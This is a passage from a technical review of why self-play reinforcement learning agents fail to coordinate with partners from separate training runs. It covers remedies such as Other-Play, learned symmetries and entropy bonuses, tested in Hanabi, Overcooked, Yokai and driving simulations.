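The collapse doesn't seem to occur in simulated driving. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained driving agents partly by self-play, and agents from five seeds reportedly drove about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. The paper's main results don't test how agents drive with new partners, because one policy drives every car in those simulations.

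The NOMAD method starts with a policy that imitates human drivers in one city, such as Boston. The policy then practises with copies of itself in a simulator built from the map of another city, such as Singapore, without recordings of drivers there. Each car gets 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. Practice raised the share of cars that reached their destinations in Singapore from 42% to about 90%.

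There are several possible reasons why separate runs would remain compatible. One is that every run starts from the human-imitating policy, and a penalty discourages the agent from abandoning actions that are likely under that policy. In the matching game, this would be like starting every run with both players already favouring A.

The map also settles which side of the road to drive on. Traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston. When Wang and colleagues put a policy that imitated Singapore's drivers on a Boston road, it kept left and one car hit another head-on. After practice on the Boston map, the cars in the same scene kept right and all reached their destinations. Because the map includes the direction of traffic, separate runs did not have to agree on a side by chance.

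Driving also depends less on a private code than Hanabi does. An agent doesn't know where the other cars are going, but it can see those nearby and partly infer their plans when they slow down or turn, without an agreed signal. Road edges and collisions rule out many of the strange habits that self-play might otherwise produce.

The rewards may matter even more, because each car mostly succeeds or fails by its own driving. In Singapore, the original Boston policy failed in 57.7% of cases, but only 3.9% of cases involved a collision with another vehicle. After practice, it failed in 7.7% of cases, and 0.7% involved a collision. Each scene lasts only nine seconds. Under these conditions, agents could have quite different habits without visibly changing how often they reach their destinations.

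It is not clear how much each of these reasons contributes. Wang and colleagues also trained agents from scratch, without the human-imitating policy. These agents reached their destinations almost every time but drove less like people. Pairing such agents across seeds would be a good test, because if they also coordinated well, the human starting point could not be the main reason.

Even then, the result might not extend to every kind of traffic. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map provides little information about local driving culture, and their measure of realism does not directly cover signals, horns or courtesy gestures. Two cars meeting on a narrow road without lanes would still have to choose which way to swerve.

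### Which features matter

The collapse can occur without a shared reward, as in laser tag, and without a limited view, as in Counter Circuit, where the cooks could see the whole kitchen. Neither feature is enough to cause it on its own. The pathfinding agents shared their reward and the apple gatherers saw only part of the map, yet both performed almost as well alongside unfamiliar agents.

Hidden information becomes a problem when one player needs to know something that only the partner can provide, and nothing in the game gives the signals a fixed meaning. This happens in Hanabi, where players must use hints to convey more than their literal meaning, and in Yokai and much of Overcooked V2. Partners who haven't trained together do better when an action itself reveals some of the missing information. In the two Demo Cook kitchens, an ingredient in the pot reveals part of the recipe, and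 these were the only Overcooked V2 kitchens where ordinary self-play had positive cross-play scores.

When nothing is hidden, whether the collapse occurs seems to depend on the number of good ways to play. Gessler and colleagues suggest that agents do well together in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages because these kitchens allow few high-scoring strategies. Counter Circuit is larger, so a new partner can create more situations that an agent has never seen. Tasks with many good solutions can still avoid the collapse if something outside the training run determines which one agents use, as the map and the human recordings do in driving.

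The loss also depends on how much harm one misunderstanding can do. An agent gathering apples might miss one when a new partner surprises it, but it can look for another. In Yokai, a single misplaced hint can make the game impossible to win, and in Hanabi, the third wrongly played card ends the game.

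## Does removing the known symmetries restore coordination?

Removing the known symmetries restores coordination only partly. Other-Play, a variant of self-play that makes symmetry-breaking conventions useless during training, has closed between a quarter and about 70% of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores, depending on the game and the learning method. It would have closed the whole gap if arbitrary choices between symmetric options were the only cause and training worked perfectly.

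### How Other-Play works

In Other-Play, an agent practises with a randomly relabelled version of its partner. Hu and colleagues write the objective as

π* = arg max E_φ J(π1, φ(π2)),

where E_φ is the average over all the symmetries φ that the designer has listed, each equally likely.

The formula relabels only one player, but this has the same effect as relabelling both independently. Relabelling a whole team does not change its score, so we can apply a second random symmetry ψ to both players:

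E J(π1, φ(π2)) = E J(ψ(π1), ψφ(π2)).

Here ψφ means relabelling by φ and then by ψ. For any fixed ψ, as φ ranges over all the symmetries, ψφ equals each symmetry exactly once. So ψφ is a uniformly random symmetry and is independent of ψ. If we call it χ, the objective becomes E J(ψ(π1), χ(π2)). This is the average score of two players who each independently pick a random relabelling before the game. In Hu and colleagues' terms, each player uses a uniform mixture of relabelled policies.

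Within a single run, Other-Play in effect trains agents for cross-play, but only between relabelled copies of one convention. Two agents from separate runs match this training situation if their conventions differ only by a relabelling.

In the cat-and-dog signalling game, the only symmetry, apart from leaving everything as it is, swaps the two pets. Forkel and colleagues calculate that either private code scores 10 when paired with itself and −10 when paired with its relabelled version, so its Other-Play score, the average of the two, is 0. Showing Bob the pet scores 7 under both labellings, so Other-Play selects it.

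In Hanabi, the listed symmetries are the 120 permutations of the five card colours. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) notes that these leave the game unchanged as long as the players have no outside information about the colours. At the start of each training game, the program draws a separate permutation for each agent and uses it to translate every colour the agent sees and every colour hint the agent gives.

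Suppose the agents try to learn a code in which each hint colour stands for a different card to play. To get its partner to play the first card, an agent hints the colour that stands for that card under its own labels. The partner sees the hint under other labels, so it reads the intended message only one time in five. The partner still learns the literal information, because the hint points at the right cards and the partner sees them all as one colour. Rank hints keep their labels, so a code based on ranks works as well as before.

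Because the relabelled game is still an ordinary cooperative task, designers can add Other-Play to any self-play method. Hu and colleagues added it to SAD.

### Scores in Hanabi

Twelve SAD agents trained with Other-Play averaged 23.93 points in self-play and 15.32 in cross-play. The twelve ordinary SAD agents, which used the same four network designs, had averaged 23.97 and 2.52. The gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 21.45 points to 8.61, a reduction of about 60%, while the self-play average fell by only 0.04 points.

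Hu and colleagues also trained a version with an auxiliary task, in which the network predicts whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or unknown. With both Other-Play and this task, cross-play rose to 22.07 and self-play was 24.06, a gap of only 2 points. Part of the improvement came from the auxiliary task, since SAD with that task but without Other-Play scored 17.65 in cross-play. Other-Play added 12.8 points to plain SAD but 4.4 to SAD with the auxiliary task, so the two additions seem to remove some of the same disagreements.

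Hu and colleagues tried three other training methods that do not use the symmetries. Two came from theories of how people reason about one another. In level-k reasoning, a level-1 agent learns to do well with a partner that moves at random, a level-2 agent learns to do well with level 1, and so on. In a cognitive hierarchy, each agent learns to do well with a mixture of all the levels below it. They hoped that agents built up from the same random starting point would have less room for arbitrary choices.

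Both methods trained slowly and produced weak players. Five levels of the cognitive hierarchy took several days to train, and no level averaged more than 2.5 points in cross-play. The best of ten levels of level-k reasoning averaged 6.87 points in cross-play and 10.26 in self-play, but the next level averaged 2.05 and 6.54.

For the third method, Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four agents each, pairing agents at random within each population. Agents averaged about 23.5 points with partners from their own population and 20 with partners from the other. Hu and colleagues still count this as a failure, because the two populations used colour hints in very different ways. The two populations scored well together mainly because they seldom gave such hints. Their settings differed less than those of the twelve SAD agents, so the 20 points are not directly comparable with the 15.32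 for Other-Play.

Hu and colleagues say that, in hindsight, one could have predicted these results from the lever game. A partner that chooses among the ten levers at random matches any given lever one time in ten. The level-1 agent averages 0.1 points from each of the nine better levers and 0.09 from the odd one, so it picks one of the nine. Every higher level copies that choice. A population also does best by agreeing on one of the nine. So neither method leads agents to choose the odd lever, which is the one strangers could find independently.

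This argument explains why the methods offer no guarantee, but it doesn't show that they must fail in Hanabi. Cui, Hu and colleagues later reached 22.14 points in cross-play by training all the levels of level-k reasoning at the same time (*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, 2021). They still reached 17.17 when they trained the levels one after another, so part of the earlier failure probably came from the implementation.

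### What survives the relabelling

The remaining gap of 8.61 points was spread very unevenly over the twelve Other-Play agents. Without the worst agent, the average cross-play score rises from 15.32 to 18.28. These two averages imply that the worst agent scored about half a point on average with the other eleven, although all twelve scored close to 24 with themselves. If we leave out the worst agent in each group, Other-Play closes about 73% of SAD's gap instead of 60%.

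In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues describe this outlier as the only one of the twelve runs that learned to signal plays mainly through colours. Its agents took a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This rule treats all colours alike, so permuting them leaves the policy unchanged, and its Other-Play score equals its self-play score. A rule that any colour means "play your first card" would also be unchanged by the permutation, but it would conflict with the first rule in every game.

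The other source of disagreement was network size. The three agents with the simplest network, which had one ordinary layer before the memory layers and no connection bypassing them, cooperated almost perfectly. With more complex networks, different strategies appeared and cross-play scores fell. A small network may be able to express fewer conventions, but three runs per design are too few to be sure.

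Much of the gap also returns in games with more players. With a later program that included the auxiliary task, two-player Other-Play agents lost 2.4 points in cross-play. In three-player games, ten runs averaged 23.98 points in self-play but 17.36 in teams of agents from three different runs, a loss of 6.6. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) also reports high self-play and poor cross-play scores for Other-Play with three, four and five players.

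The colour permutations are the same for any number of players, so the larger loss is not due to extra colour symmetries. Two-player agents kept 90% of their score in cross-play, and a team of three contains three pairs, so the simple model of incompatible pairs predicts 0.90³ × 23.98, or about 17.5 points. This is close to the measured 17.36, but as before, the match is only suggestive.

### Several best policies

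Hu and colleagues argued that Other-Play is the best possible method for designers who can agree on an algorithm but not on labels. Treutlein and colleagues found that the proof assumes a single best policy. When there are several best policies, separate runs can learn different ones, and the objective doesn't require them to be compatible.

Their example has two levers and two rounds. In each round, two players earn 1 point if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and both see the first result before choosing again. The levers are symmetric, so under Other-Play the players have to choose at random in the first round. If they match, they have two equally good plans for the second round. Both can repeat their choice, or both can switch.

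Either plan earns 0.5 points on average if both players follow it. The first round averages 0, because matches and misses are equally likely. In the half of games where the players matched, they match again and earn 1 more point. In the other half, they choose at random again and average 0. But if one player repeats after a match and the other switches, they miss after every initial match and average −0.5. Goyal and Janssen's objection about what to do after a success therefore applies to a learning algorithm too. When Treutlein and colleagues trained agents on the game, some runs learned one plan and some the other, equally well, but agents with different plans did badly together.

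No relabelling turns "repeat" into "switch", because swapping the two levers throughout the game leaves both plans unchanged. With three levers the problem disappears. Players who abandon the lever they matched on have two others to choose from and can't tell which one their partner will take.

Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the 8-point gap left by plain Other-Play in Hanabi may have the same cause, rather than imperfect training. The agent that played its fifth card is evidence for this, because it had learned the game about as well as the others but used a convention from a different family.

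One remedy is to add a tie-breaking rule. In Treutlein and colleagues' version, each designer trains up to 32 policies with Other-Play, removes the labels from records of each policy's games, and scores the records using a neural network with fixed random weights. The designer keeps the policy with the highest average score. The chosen policies were almost perfectly compatible in the lever games, and Treutlein and colleagues prove that Other-Play with a suitable tie-breaking rule is optimal when designers share no labels.

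They are not satisfied with this solution, even though it is optimal, because all the designers have to agree in advance to use the same random network, which is itself an arbitrary convention. A natural preference, such as repeating what worked, would be better, but some tasks offer none.

In a second lever game, one player has an extra task in the final round, so the two players are no longer interchangeable. After a miss, the best policies under Other-Play have one particular player switch levers while the other stays. Which player should switch seems arbitrary, and if both switch, they miss again. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random until they match. Other-Play never learns this cautious policy because it scores lower within a run, so no tie-break can select it. Treutlein and colleagues propose that designers should share only high-level ideas, without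 code, parameters or random seeds, but they acknowledge that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

### Symmetries that nobody listed

Other-Play also depends on the designer knowing the symmetries. It is easy to see that card colours are interchangeable, but many tasks have less obvious symmetries. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding them is, in general, as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes.

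Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, let agents learn relabellings instead, and they also loosened the definition. An expected return symmetry need not leave the task unchanged. It only has to turn every policy that is optimal in self-play into another optimal one. (The formal definition uses policies that keep some randomness, so that a relabelling must also make sense in situations that a perfect player would avoid.)

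All ordinary symmetries are expected return symmetries, but so are some other relabellings. Suppose two players earn a point immediately if they both choose A, and a point one step later if they both choose B. Swapping A and B changes when the reward arrives, so it is not an ordinary symmetry. It is still an expected return symmetry because it turns one optimal convention into the other.

For Hanabi, each designer trains several ordinary self-play policies and freezes them. The designer then swaps two actions, for example a colour hint and a rank hint, and trains a network to relabel the observations so that the frozen policies still score as highly as possible. After trying 64 random swaps, the designer keeps the 11 relabellings that best preserve the score and uses them to train a new agent with Other-Play. Designers work separately and don't share the relabellings they find.

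| Two-player Hanabi, IPPO | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| Other-Play, all 120 colour permutations | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| Other-Play, 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

With IPPO, the colour permutations reduced the gap by only 24%, from 20.02 points to 15.20, while the learned relabellings reduced it by about 90%. The agents that used the 120 permutations had learned Hanabi well, so weak play does not explain their low cross-play scores. The most likely explanation is that separate runs still learned different conventions that treat all colours alike, and that the learned relabellings mapped many of those conventions onto one another.

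Muglich and colleagues also removed the symmetry breaking after training. They averaged each ordinary agent's action probabilities over all 120 relabelled versions of its policy, which forces the agent to treat every colour alike. The median cross-play score rose only from 0.12 to 0.14. This is a weaker test than Other-Play, because the agents lose their colour code without having practised a replacement. But it shows that treating the colours alike is not enough to make an agent a good partner.

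The learned relabellings worked far less well in Overcooked V2. In the simple Grounded Coordination kitchen, where one cook can give up points to show the other the recipe, ordinary agents averaged 162.3 points in self-play and 6.7 in cross-play. With learned relabellings, the scores were 27.8 and 15.8. The gap shrank from about 156 points to 12, but nearly all of that was because the agents did worse in self-play. Muglich and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends heavily on which policies it learns the relabellings from. The method also cannot solve the two-round lever game, because no relabelling turns the plan of repeating into the plan of switching.

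### How much does symmetry explain?

Other-Play's results also vary in other games. Chirra and colleagues collect scores from earlier studies of Overcooked V2 and nine-card Yokai, which the table compares with the Hanabi results. The Overcooked V2 row averages the six kitchens.

| Game and method | Gap in ordinary self-play | Gap with Other-Play | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi, SAD | 21.45 | 8.61 | 60% |
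| Hanabi, IPPO | 20.02 | 15.20 | 24% |
| Yokai, nine cards | 5.9 | 1.8 | 69% |
| Overcooked V2 | 187.7 | 126.7 | 33% |

In Yokai, Other-Play agents averaged 6.6 points in self-play and 4.8 in cross-play, compared with 7.5 and 1.6 for ordinary agents. The gap between self-play and cross-play therefore shrank by 4.1 points, of which 3.2 came from better cross-play and 0.9 from weaker self-play. In a harder version, where players have to remember the colours they have seen, Other-Play agents scored zero even in self-play, so that result is not evidence about their conventions.

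In Overcooked V2, Other-Play narrowed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores, but nearly half of the reduction came from weaker self-play. Cross-play scores rose by 32 points on average, while self-play scores fell by 29. In the simple Demo Cook kitchen, for example, Other-Play averaged 149 in self-play and 47 in cross-play, compared with 172 and 36 for ordinary agents. Scores varied so much between pairings that the 11-point rise in cross-play could easily be chance. Cross-play scores were still negative in three of the six kitchens.

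Comparing Other-Play with Gessler and colleagues' state augmentation, which starts practice from a wider range of situations, helps separate the causes of failure with new partners. In the simple Demo Cook kitchen, where an ingredient in the pot partly reveals the recipe, augmentation raised cross-play scores by 76 points and Other-Play raised them by only 11. In the simple Test-Time kitchen, where cooks must rely on arbitrary signals, augmentation raised scores by 26 points and Other-Play by 78. If these differences hold up with more runs, broken symmetries matter most where nothing in the task gives a signal its meaning.

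The shares in the table only approximate how much symmetry breaking contributes. They may be too high, because a partner with changing labels is less predictable, and practice with such a partner could make an agent more robust in general. They may also be too low, because training can fall short of the best Other-Play policy and designers can overlook symmetries. For instance, the original version of Other-Play doesn't consider swapping the players.

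Even so, removing the colour symmetry in Hanabi restored some coordination but not all of it. Changing only the colour labels during training raised SAD's cross-play score sixfold, so broken colour symmetry was a major cause of its failure with new partners. It was a smaller cause for IPPO, because three quarters of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores remained after Other-Play had made colour codes useless.

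## Is the collapse due to self-play itself or to how it is usually run?

In Hanabi, the collapse comes mostly from how researchers usually run self-play. Forkel and colleagues raised one training setting, the entropy coefficient, and agents from different runs then scored almost as well together as with their training partners. In some other games, the same change stops agents from learning private codes but leaves them playing badly.

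### Early signs that the method matters

Separate runs of the Rainbow agent in 2019 learned nearly the same strategy, an early hint that self-play itself may not cause the collapse. The researchers who trained these agents offered two possible reasons for the similarity. First, Rainbow's network received only the current situation and the last action, so it could express fewer strategies. Second, Rainbow starts with many random moves, so early teams lost all their lives and scored zero in almost every game. This may have pulled the estimated value of every action towards zero, so all runs began learning from about the same point, whatever their starting weights.

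Random moves during training also make actions less informative. In the cat-and-dog game, suppose Alice switches the light on for a cat and off for a dog, but half the time ignores the pet and picks at random. When the light is on, the pet is then a cat only 75% of the time. In *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Foerster (2019) treat this as a problem because it makes signals harder to learn from. During training, their method, SAD, therefore shows each agent what its partner would have done without the random exploration.

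Cui and colleagues see the blurring as an advantage because an agent can infer less from a more random partner's choices, so it has to rely more on what the game itself guarantees and less on arbitrary conventions. By this reasoning, SAD should produce unusually incompatible agents, and its cross-play score of 2.52 points seems to fit. But the ten SAD agents that Yu and colleagues trained averaged 14.12 points in cross-play with each other, more than agents from two simpler methods.

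Adding the auxiliary task of predicting which cards are playable also raised SAD's cross-play average substantially, to 17.65 points, or 21.09 without the worst of the twelve agents. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on information grounded in the game. It doesn't use other training runs or relabelled colours, but it builds in some human knowledge of what matters in Hanabi.

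The released SAD agent averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed only in seed. This could be an even stronger sign, but only if the agent was plain SAD, in which case the obvious comparison is with the 2.52 points for mixed network designs. If it had trained with the auxiliary task, the comparison is with 17.65 or 21.09, and 20.99 is unremarkable.

Hu and colleagues do not say which version they downloaded, and Hu and Foerster describe the auxiliary task as optional. The notes to the public code, *Other-Play & Simplified Action Decoder in Hanabi*, list the task as a September 2020 addition, after the Other-Play paper first appeared. This is evidence for plain SAD, but it is weak because the developers could have trained the released agents with code they had not yet published.

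### How an entropy bonus prevents conventions

The entropy of a policy in a given situation measures how random its next action is:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

where the sum runs over the available actions. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and highest if all actions are equally likely. The entropy coefficient, written α, sets how strongly training favours higher entropy.

In the matching game, a small shared lean towards A or B grows into a convention. Let x and y again be the numbers that store each player's preference for A. With the bonus, the training rule for player 1 becomes

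dx/dt = p(1 − p)(2q − 1 − αx),

and player 2's rule changes in the same way. The new term, −αx, pulls the preference back towards zero, and the pull increases as the preference grows. Near the balance point, the shared lean now changes at the rate

d(x + y)/dt ≈ (1 − 2α)(x + y)/8.

The lean still grows if α is below 1/2. At 0.4, for instance, both players end up choosing the same favourite action about 86% of the time. Above 1/2, the lean shrinks and the players go back to choosing at random, wherever they start.

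The same thing happens when one network controls both players. Their return, p² + (1 − p)², is lowest at p = 1/2 and highest at p = 0 and p = 1, which correspond to the two conventions. Entropy is highest at p = 1/2. Adding enough entropy to the return makes the sum concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere, so its only peak is at p = 1/2.

Forkel and colleagues prove a general version of this result for policies stored as a table of preferences θ, with a separate number for each action in each situation. Their training rule changes θ in the direction

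∇^α J(π_θ) = ∇J(π_θ) + α E[Σ γ^t ∇H(π_θ(· | τ_t))],

where τ_t is everything the players have seen and done by step t, γ discounts later steps, and the sum runs over the steps of a game. For every finite Dec-POMDP there is a finite threshold α′ such that, for any α above it:

- Training comes to rest at exactly one policy, π_α.
- Exact training in infinitely small steps approaches π_α from any starting point.
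- φ(π_α) = π_α for every symmetry φ, so the policy treats symmetric options alike.

The proof begins with an infinitely large coefficient, where rewards make no difference and training can come to rest only at completely random play. Near that point, the bonus pulls all preferences inwards, so bringing back a little reward moves the resting point without creating a second one. Preferences cannot stay very large either, because the possible returns are limited while the pull of the bonus keeps growing. Relabelling a resting point always gives a resting point, so if there is only one, relabelling must leave it unchanged, which makes it symmetric.

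The theorem does not require a list of symmetries, and it also covers conventions that cannot be turned into one another by relabelling. In the two-round lever game, some Other-Play runs could learn to repeat a successful choice while others learn to switch together. A large enough coefficient would prevent this split, but only by making the players choose at random in the second round as well.

#### The usual maximum-entropy objective

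The result depends on how training uses the entropy bonus. Most implementations of PPO, the family of methods that includes IPPO, use it to make the current choice more random, without accounting for how that choice affects randomness later in the game. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning instead adds entropy to the reward, so an agent also gains by reaching situations where it can act randomly.

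Forkel and colleagues show how this second version can encourage conventions. In their three-action game, two players earn 2 points if they match on action 1 or action 2, lose 2 if one picks action 1 and the other picks action 2, and earn 1 if either plays the safe action 3. If a score of 2 opens an extra round with ten actions that all earn nothing, random play in that round gives each player an entropy of log 10, or about 2.30. A pair that always matches on action 1 gets this entropy in every game. A pair that plays at random throughout reaches the extra round in only two games out of nine, and its total entropy averages about 1.61 per player. Raising the coefficient therefore strengthens the incentive to settle on action 1 or action 2.

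### From random agents to good ones

Above the threshold, the policy may be so random that it scores badly. Forkel and colleagues therefore greedify it after training, so that it always takes the most probable action and chooses between exact ties with equal probability. A policy that treats symmetric options alike still does so after this change.

The original three-action game, without the extra round, shows both steps. Suppose the players choose actions 1 and 2 with the same probability p, and both develop a slight preference for action 1. If the stored preferences for the two actions differ by a small amount d, the probabilities differ by about pd. Action 1 earns each player 4pd more than action 2, while the bonus counteracts the preference with strength αd. The preference grows if 4p is larger than α and fades if 4p is smaller.

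Training with the bonus stops changing the policy when each action's probability is proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the action's average payoff and α is the bonus coefficient. For the balanced policy, a coefficient of 1.0 gives a p of about 0.27. The lean then grows, because 4p is 1.08, which is above the coefficient. At a coefficient of 1.2, p is about 0.28 and 4p is 1.11, which is below the coefficient, so the lean fades. Forkel and colleagues also place the threshold between 1.0 and 1.2.

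At 1.2, each player takes the safe action 44% of the time and each of the other two 28% of the time, and the pair averages about 0.69 points. After greedification, each player always takes the safe action and earns 1 point with any partner trained the same way.

### Hanabi with a stronger bonus

At the common coefficient of 0.01, IPPO agents averaged 15.45 points across runs in two-player Hanabi and 0.31 in four-player games. Forkel and colleagues then tried coefficients from 0.01 to 0.10 in the two-player game. Cross-play scores were highest at 0.05, so they trained new runs at that value to check that the result was not due to lucky seeds.

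The table gives greedified scores for two network designs. The standard design stores everything the agent has seen, while the split design stores only what all players can see and processes the current cards of the agent's teammates separately.

| Players | Coefficient | Self-play, standard | Cross-play, standard | Self-play, split | Cross-play, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 | 24.49 | 24.46 |
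| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 | 24.66 | 24.55 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 | 24.55 | 24.30 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 | 23.73 | 23.59 |

Only the five-player agents with the standard network still lost more than a quarter of a point when playing with strangers. The four- and five-player averages each come from a single group of runs, so their exact values are uncertain, but the rise from near zero to above 21 points is far too large for seating order to explain.

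These agents also do slightly better than those trained by off-belief learning, a method designed for play with strangers. Forkel and colleagues trained their own version of it, which averaged 24.30 points across runs with two players, the same as the best earlier published result. With three players it averaged 24.47, better than IPPO with the standard network but worse than IPPO with the split one. The differences are small, but IPPO is much simpler. It took 10 billion training steps, while six levels of off-belief learning took 35 billion and also needed a second network to guess the hidden cards.

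The high-entropy agents almost certainly still use conventions, because agents cannot score above 24 with literal hints alone, but separate runs now learn compatible ones. Agents trained with different entropy coefficients also cooperated almost perfectly, provided both coefficients were high enough, so designers would not have to agree on the exact value.

The theorem motivated this experiment but does not fully explain its success. The coefficient used in the proof grows with the number of actions times the largest possible return, so for Hanabi it is far above 0.05. The real threshold may be much lower. Hanabi agents also use neural networks instead of tables and estimate gradients from sampled games instead of computing them exactly.

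An earlier version of the paper extended the theorem to training with sampled gradients, as long as the gradients were correct on average and the steps shrank over time. Forkel and colleagues have since withdrawn that claim, and the current theorem covers only training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

Step size can affect whether self-play reaches the equilibrium that theory predicts. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) tested a related form of self-play on small games with many equilibria, where theory predicts that training will select the most random one. With the default settings, runs of one game ended at different near-equilibria, and runs of another did not converge. With smaller steps, runs of both games reached the predicted equilibrium. A run can therefore look finished without having reached the predicted policy.

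### The critic and the network's memory

Besides the entropy coefficient, a setting called λ also matters. It controls how much training relies on the critic's predictions, whose errors can favour one of two equivalent actions. When λ is 0, the estimate of a move's value depends almost entirely on the critic's prediction for the next step, and when λ is 1, it uses the points the team went on to score. Forkel and colleagues trained four two-player Hanabi agents for each combination in the table, which gives self-play scores followed by cross-play scores.

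| λ | Coefficient 0.01 | Coefficient 0.05 | Coefficient 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.75 / 18.04 | 22.45 / 20.09 | 22.12 / 20.99 |
| 0.5 | 24.43 / 5.58 | 24.43 / 7.94 | 24.16 / 22.13 |
| 0.8 | 24.41 / 14.36 | 24.51 / 16.18 | 24.35 / 24.32 |
| 0.9 | 24.18 / 22.78 | 24.47 / 24.48 | 24.14 / 24.13 |
| 0.95 | 24.16 / 22.59 | 24.31 / 24.23 | 14.99 / 14.99 |
| 1 | 23.52 / 23.14 | 14.96 / 14.96 | 10.07 / 10.07 |

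A coefficient of 0.05 closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores only when λ was at least 0.9. With λ at 0.5, agents averaged 24.43 points in self-play and 7.94 when paired with agents from other runs. But agents trained with the low coefficient of 0.01 lost only 0.38 points in cross-play when λ was 1. The critic's errors may therefore cause a good deal of the disagreement between runs. Four runs are too few to estimate the averages precisely in the worst settings, where scores varied widely between pairs, but the problem doesn't show in the self-play scores for those settings.

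Forkel and colleagues also repeated the two-player experiment with agents that have no memory, whose network sees only the latest observation and the partner's last action. These agents did much worse in cross-play than agents with memory. Forkel and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory has to convey more with each action, which requires more specialised conventions.

This casts doubt on short memory as an explanation for Rainbow's consistency. Rainbow's memory was equally short, but its runs mostly agreed. Short memory may limit the number of possible strategies and still make the remaining ones less compatible, in which case Rainbow's runs agreed for some other reason. Heavy early exploration may be that reason, since it keeps agents close to random play at the start of training, much as a strong entropy bonus does.

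### Games in which more entropy is not enough

In the cat-and-dog game, where showing Bob the pet carries a 3-point penalty, Forkel and colleagues found that at coefficients of 8.1 and above, Alice learned to show the pet and Bob learned to trust only what he saw. The coefficient is much larger than in Hanabi, partly because its effect depends on the size of the rewards, which range from −10 to 10 in this game.

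They then raised the penalty for showing the pet to 8 points. Showing the pet is still the best policy with strangers, because it earns 2 points while ending the game early earns 1. But no coefficient led agents to learn this policy, because once the coefficient was high enough to prevent private codes, Alice ended the game early instead.

The formula for the resting point explains why. At a coefficient of 8, when Bob has seen the pet, he names it correctly about 71% of the time, names the wrong one 6% of the time, and otherwise takes his small guaranteed reward. Showing him the pet earns about 6.8 points on average before the deduction for showing it. With a deduction of 3, Alice gains 3.8 points, which is better than the 1 point for ending the game. With a deduction of 8, she loses 1.2. Showing the pet would then be the better choice only if Bob were more reliable, which requires a coefficient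 below about 4, but private codes form at any coefficient below about 8. Greedification doesn't help because Alice has already learned to avoid the better option by then, whereas Other-Play and off-belief learning both find that option.

A high entropy coefficient has a different weakness in another small game. Two players earn 3 points if they both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, 2 points if they both choose action 3, and nothing otherwise. Strangers should choose action 3. With a high coefficient, however, the players choose actions 1 and 2 equally often and action 3 less often, because it earns fewer points. Greedification then leaves them choosing at random between 1 and 2, for an average of 1.5 points. Forkel and colleagues conclude that a high coefficient stops agents from breaking symmetries but does not teach them to exploit symmetries. The ten-lever game has the same structure,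 so more entropy would not lead agents to the odd lever there either.

In practice, the result in this game could be even worse, because a trained network will almost never give two actions exactly the same probability, and greedification turns even a tiny difference into a fixed choice. One run would then always choose action 1 and another always action 2. Each would earn 3 points when paired with itself and nothing when paired with the other, as in the original problem.

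The problem also occurs outside toy games, in Yokai, where players sort face-down cards by colour. Forkel and colleagues trained 16 agents at each coefficient on the nine-card version. The gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the coefficient was so high that agents no longer learned to play effectively, though they acknowledge that other settings might do better. A moderate increase can still help in Yokai when combined with Other-Play. Wolski and colleagues found that Other-Play agents trained with a coefficient of 0.05 consistently had higher self-play scores than those trained with 0.01.

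The evidence from Overcooked is mixed. In the original kitchens, Forkel and colleagues found that self-play and cross-play scores met as the entropy coefficient rose. But in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025), high-entropy agents still had very low cross-play scores in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the two kitchens with the most room for different strategies. Their coefficient may have been below the threshold for those kitchens. In Forced Coordination, self-play runs often settled on a single strategy, but the high-entropy runs could not cooperate at all with runs trained at another coefficient. Agents trained from different seeds at one coefficient may therefore cooperate with each other but still fail with agents whose designers chose a different coefficient.

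### What is left of the older view

The self-play objective allows incompatible agents, but it does not determine which of many equally good policies a run will reach. That depends on the learning rule and its settings. In Hanabi, a common default left the choice largely to chance. Earlier studies often treated incompatible agents as the normal product of self-play.

Some of the benefits credited to specialised methods may therefore reflect weak baselines. IPPO with Other-Play averaged 8.61 points in Muglich and colleagues' cross-play tests. A higher entropy coefficient and greedification brought IPPO to 24.45 without any information about symmetries. The two studies used different programs, so the difference between these scores does not exactly measure the coefficient's contribution. Even so, a new method should have to beat self-play with a well-chosen coefficient, and Forkel and colleagues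 recommend testing a much wider range of values than usual.

Choosing the coefficient also uses information that ordinary self-play lacks. To find the threshold, a designer trains several runs at each value and checks where self-play and cross-play scores meet. No agent trains with a partner from another run, but the designer uses the scores of such pairings to decide which agents to keep. Someone who tuned the same program on self-play scores alone would have little reason to change the coefficient from 0.01, which gave 24.51 points with two players, compared with 24.48 at 0.05.

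Those two scores also suggest that Hanabi responds so well because agents give up almost nothing by learning conventions that other runs will share. In the cat-and-dog game with a penalty for the reveal, by contrast, a private code earns 10 points and the best policy for playing with strangers earns 2. The older view still holds for tasks like this, where agents in self-play have a strong incentive to use an arbitrary code, and enough randomness to prevent one also prevents them from finding the best alternative.

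## Do agents that agree with each other also cooperate with people and other kinds of agent?

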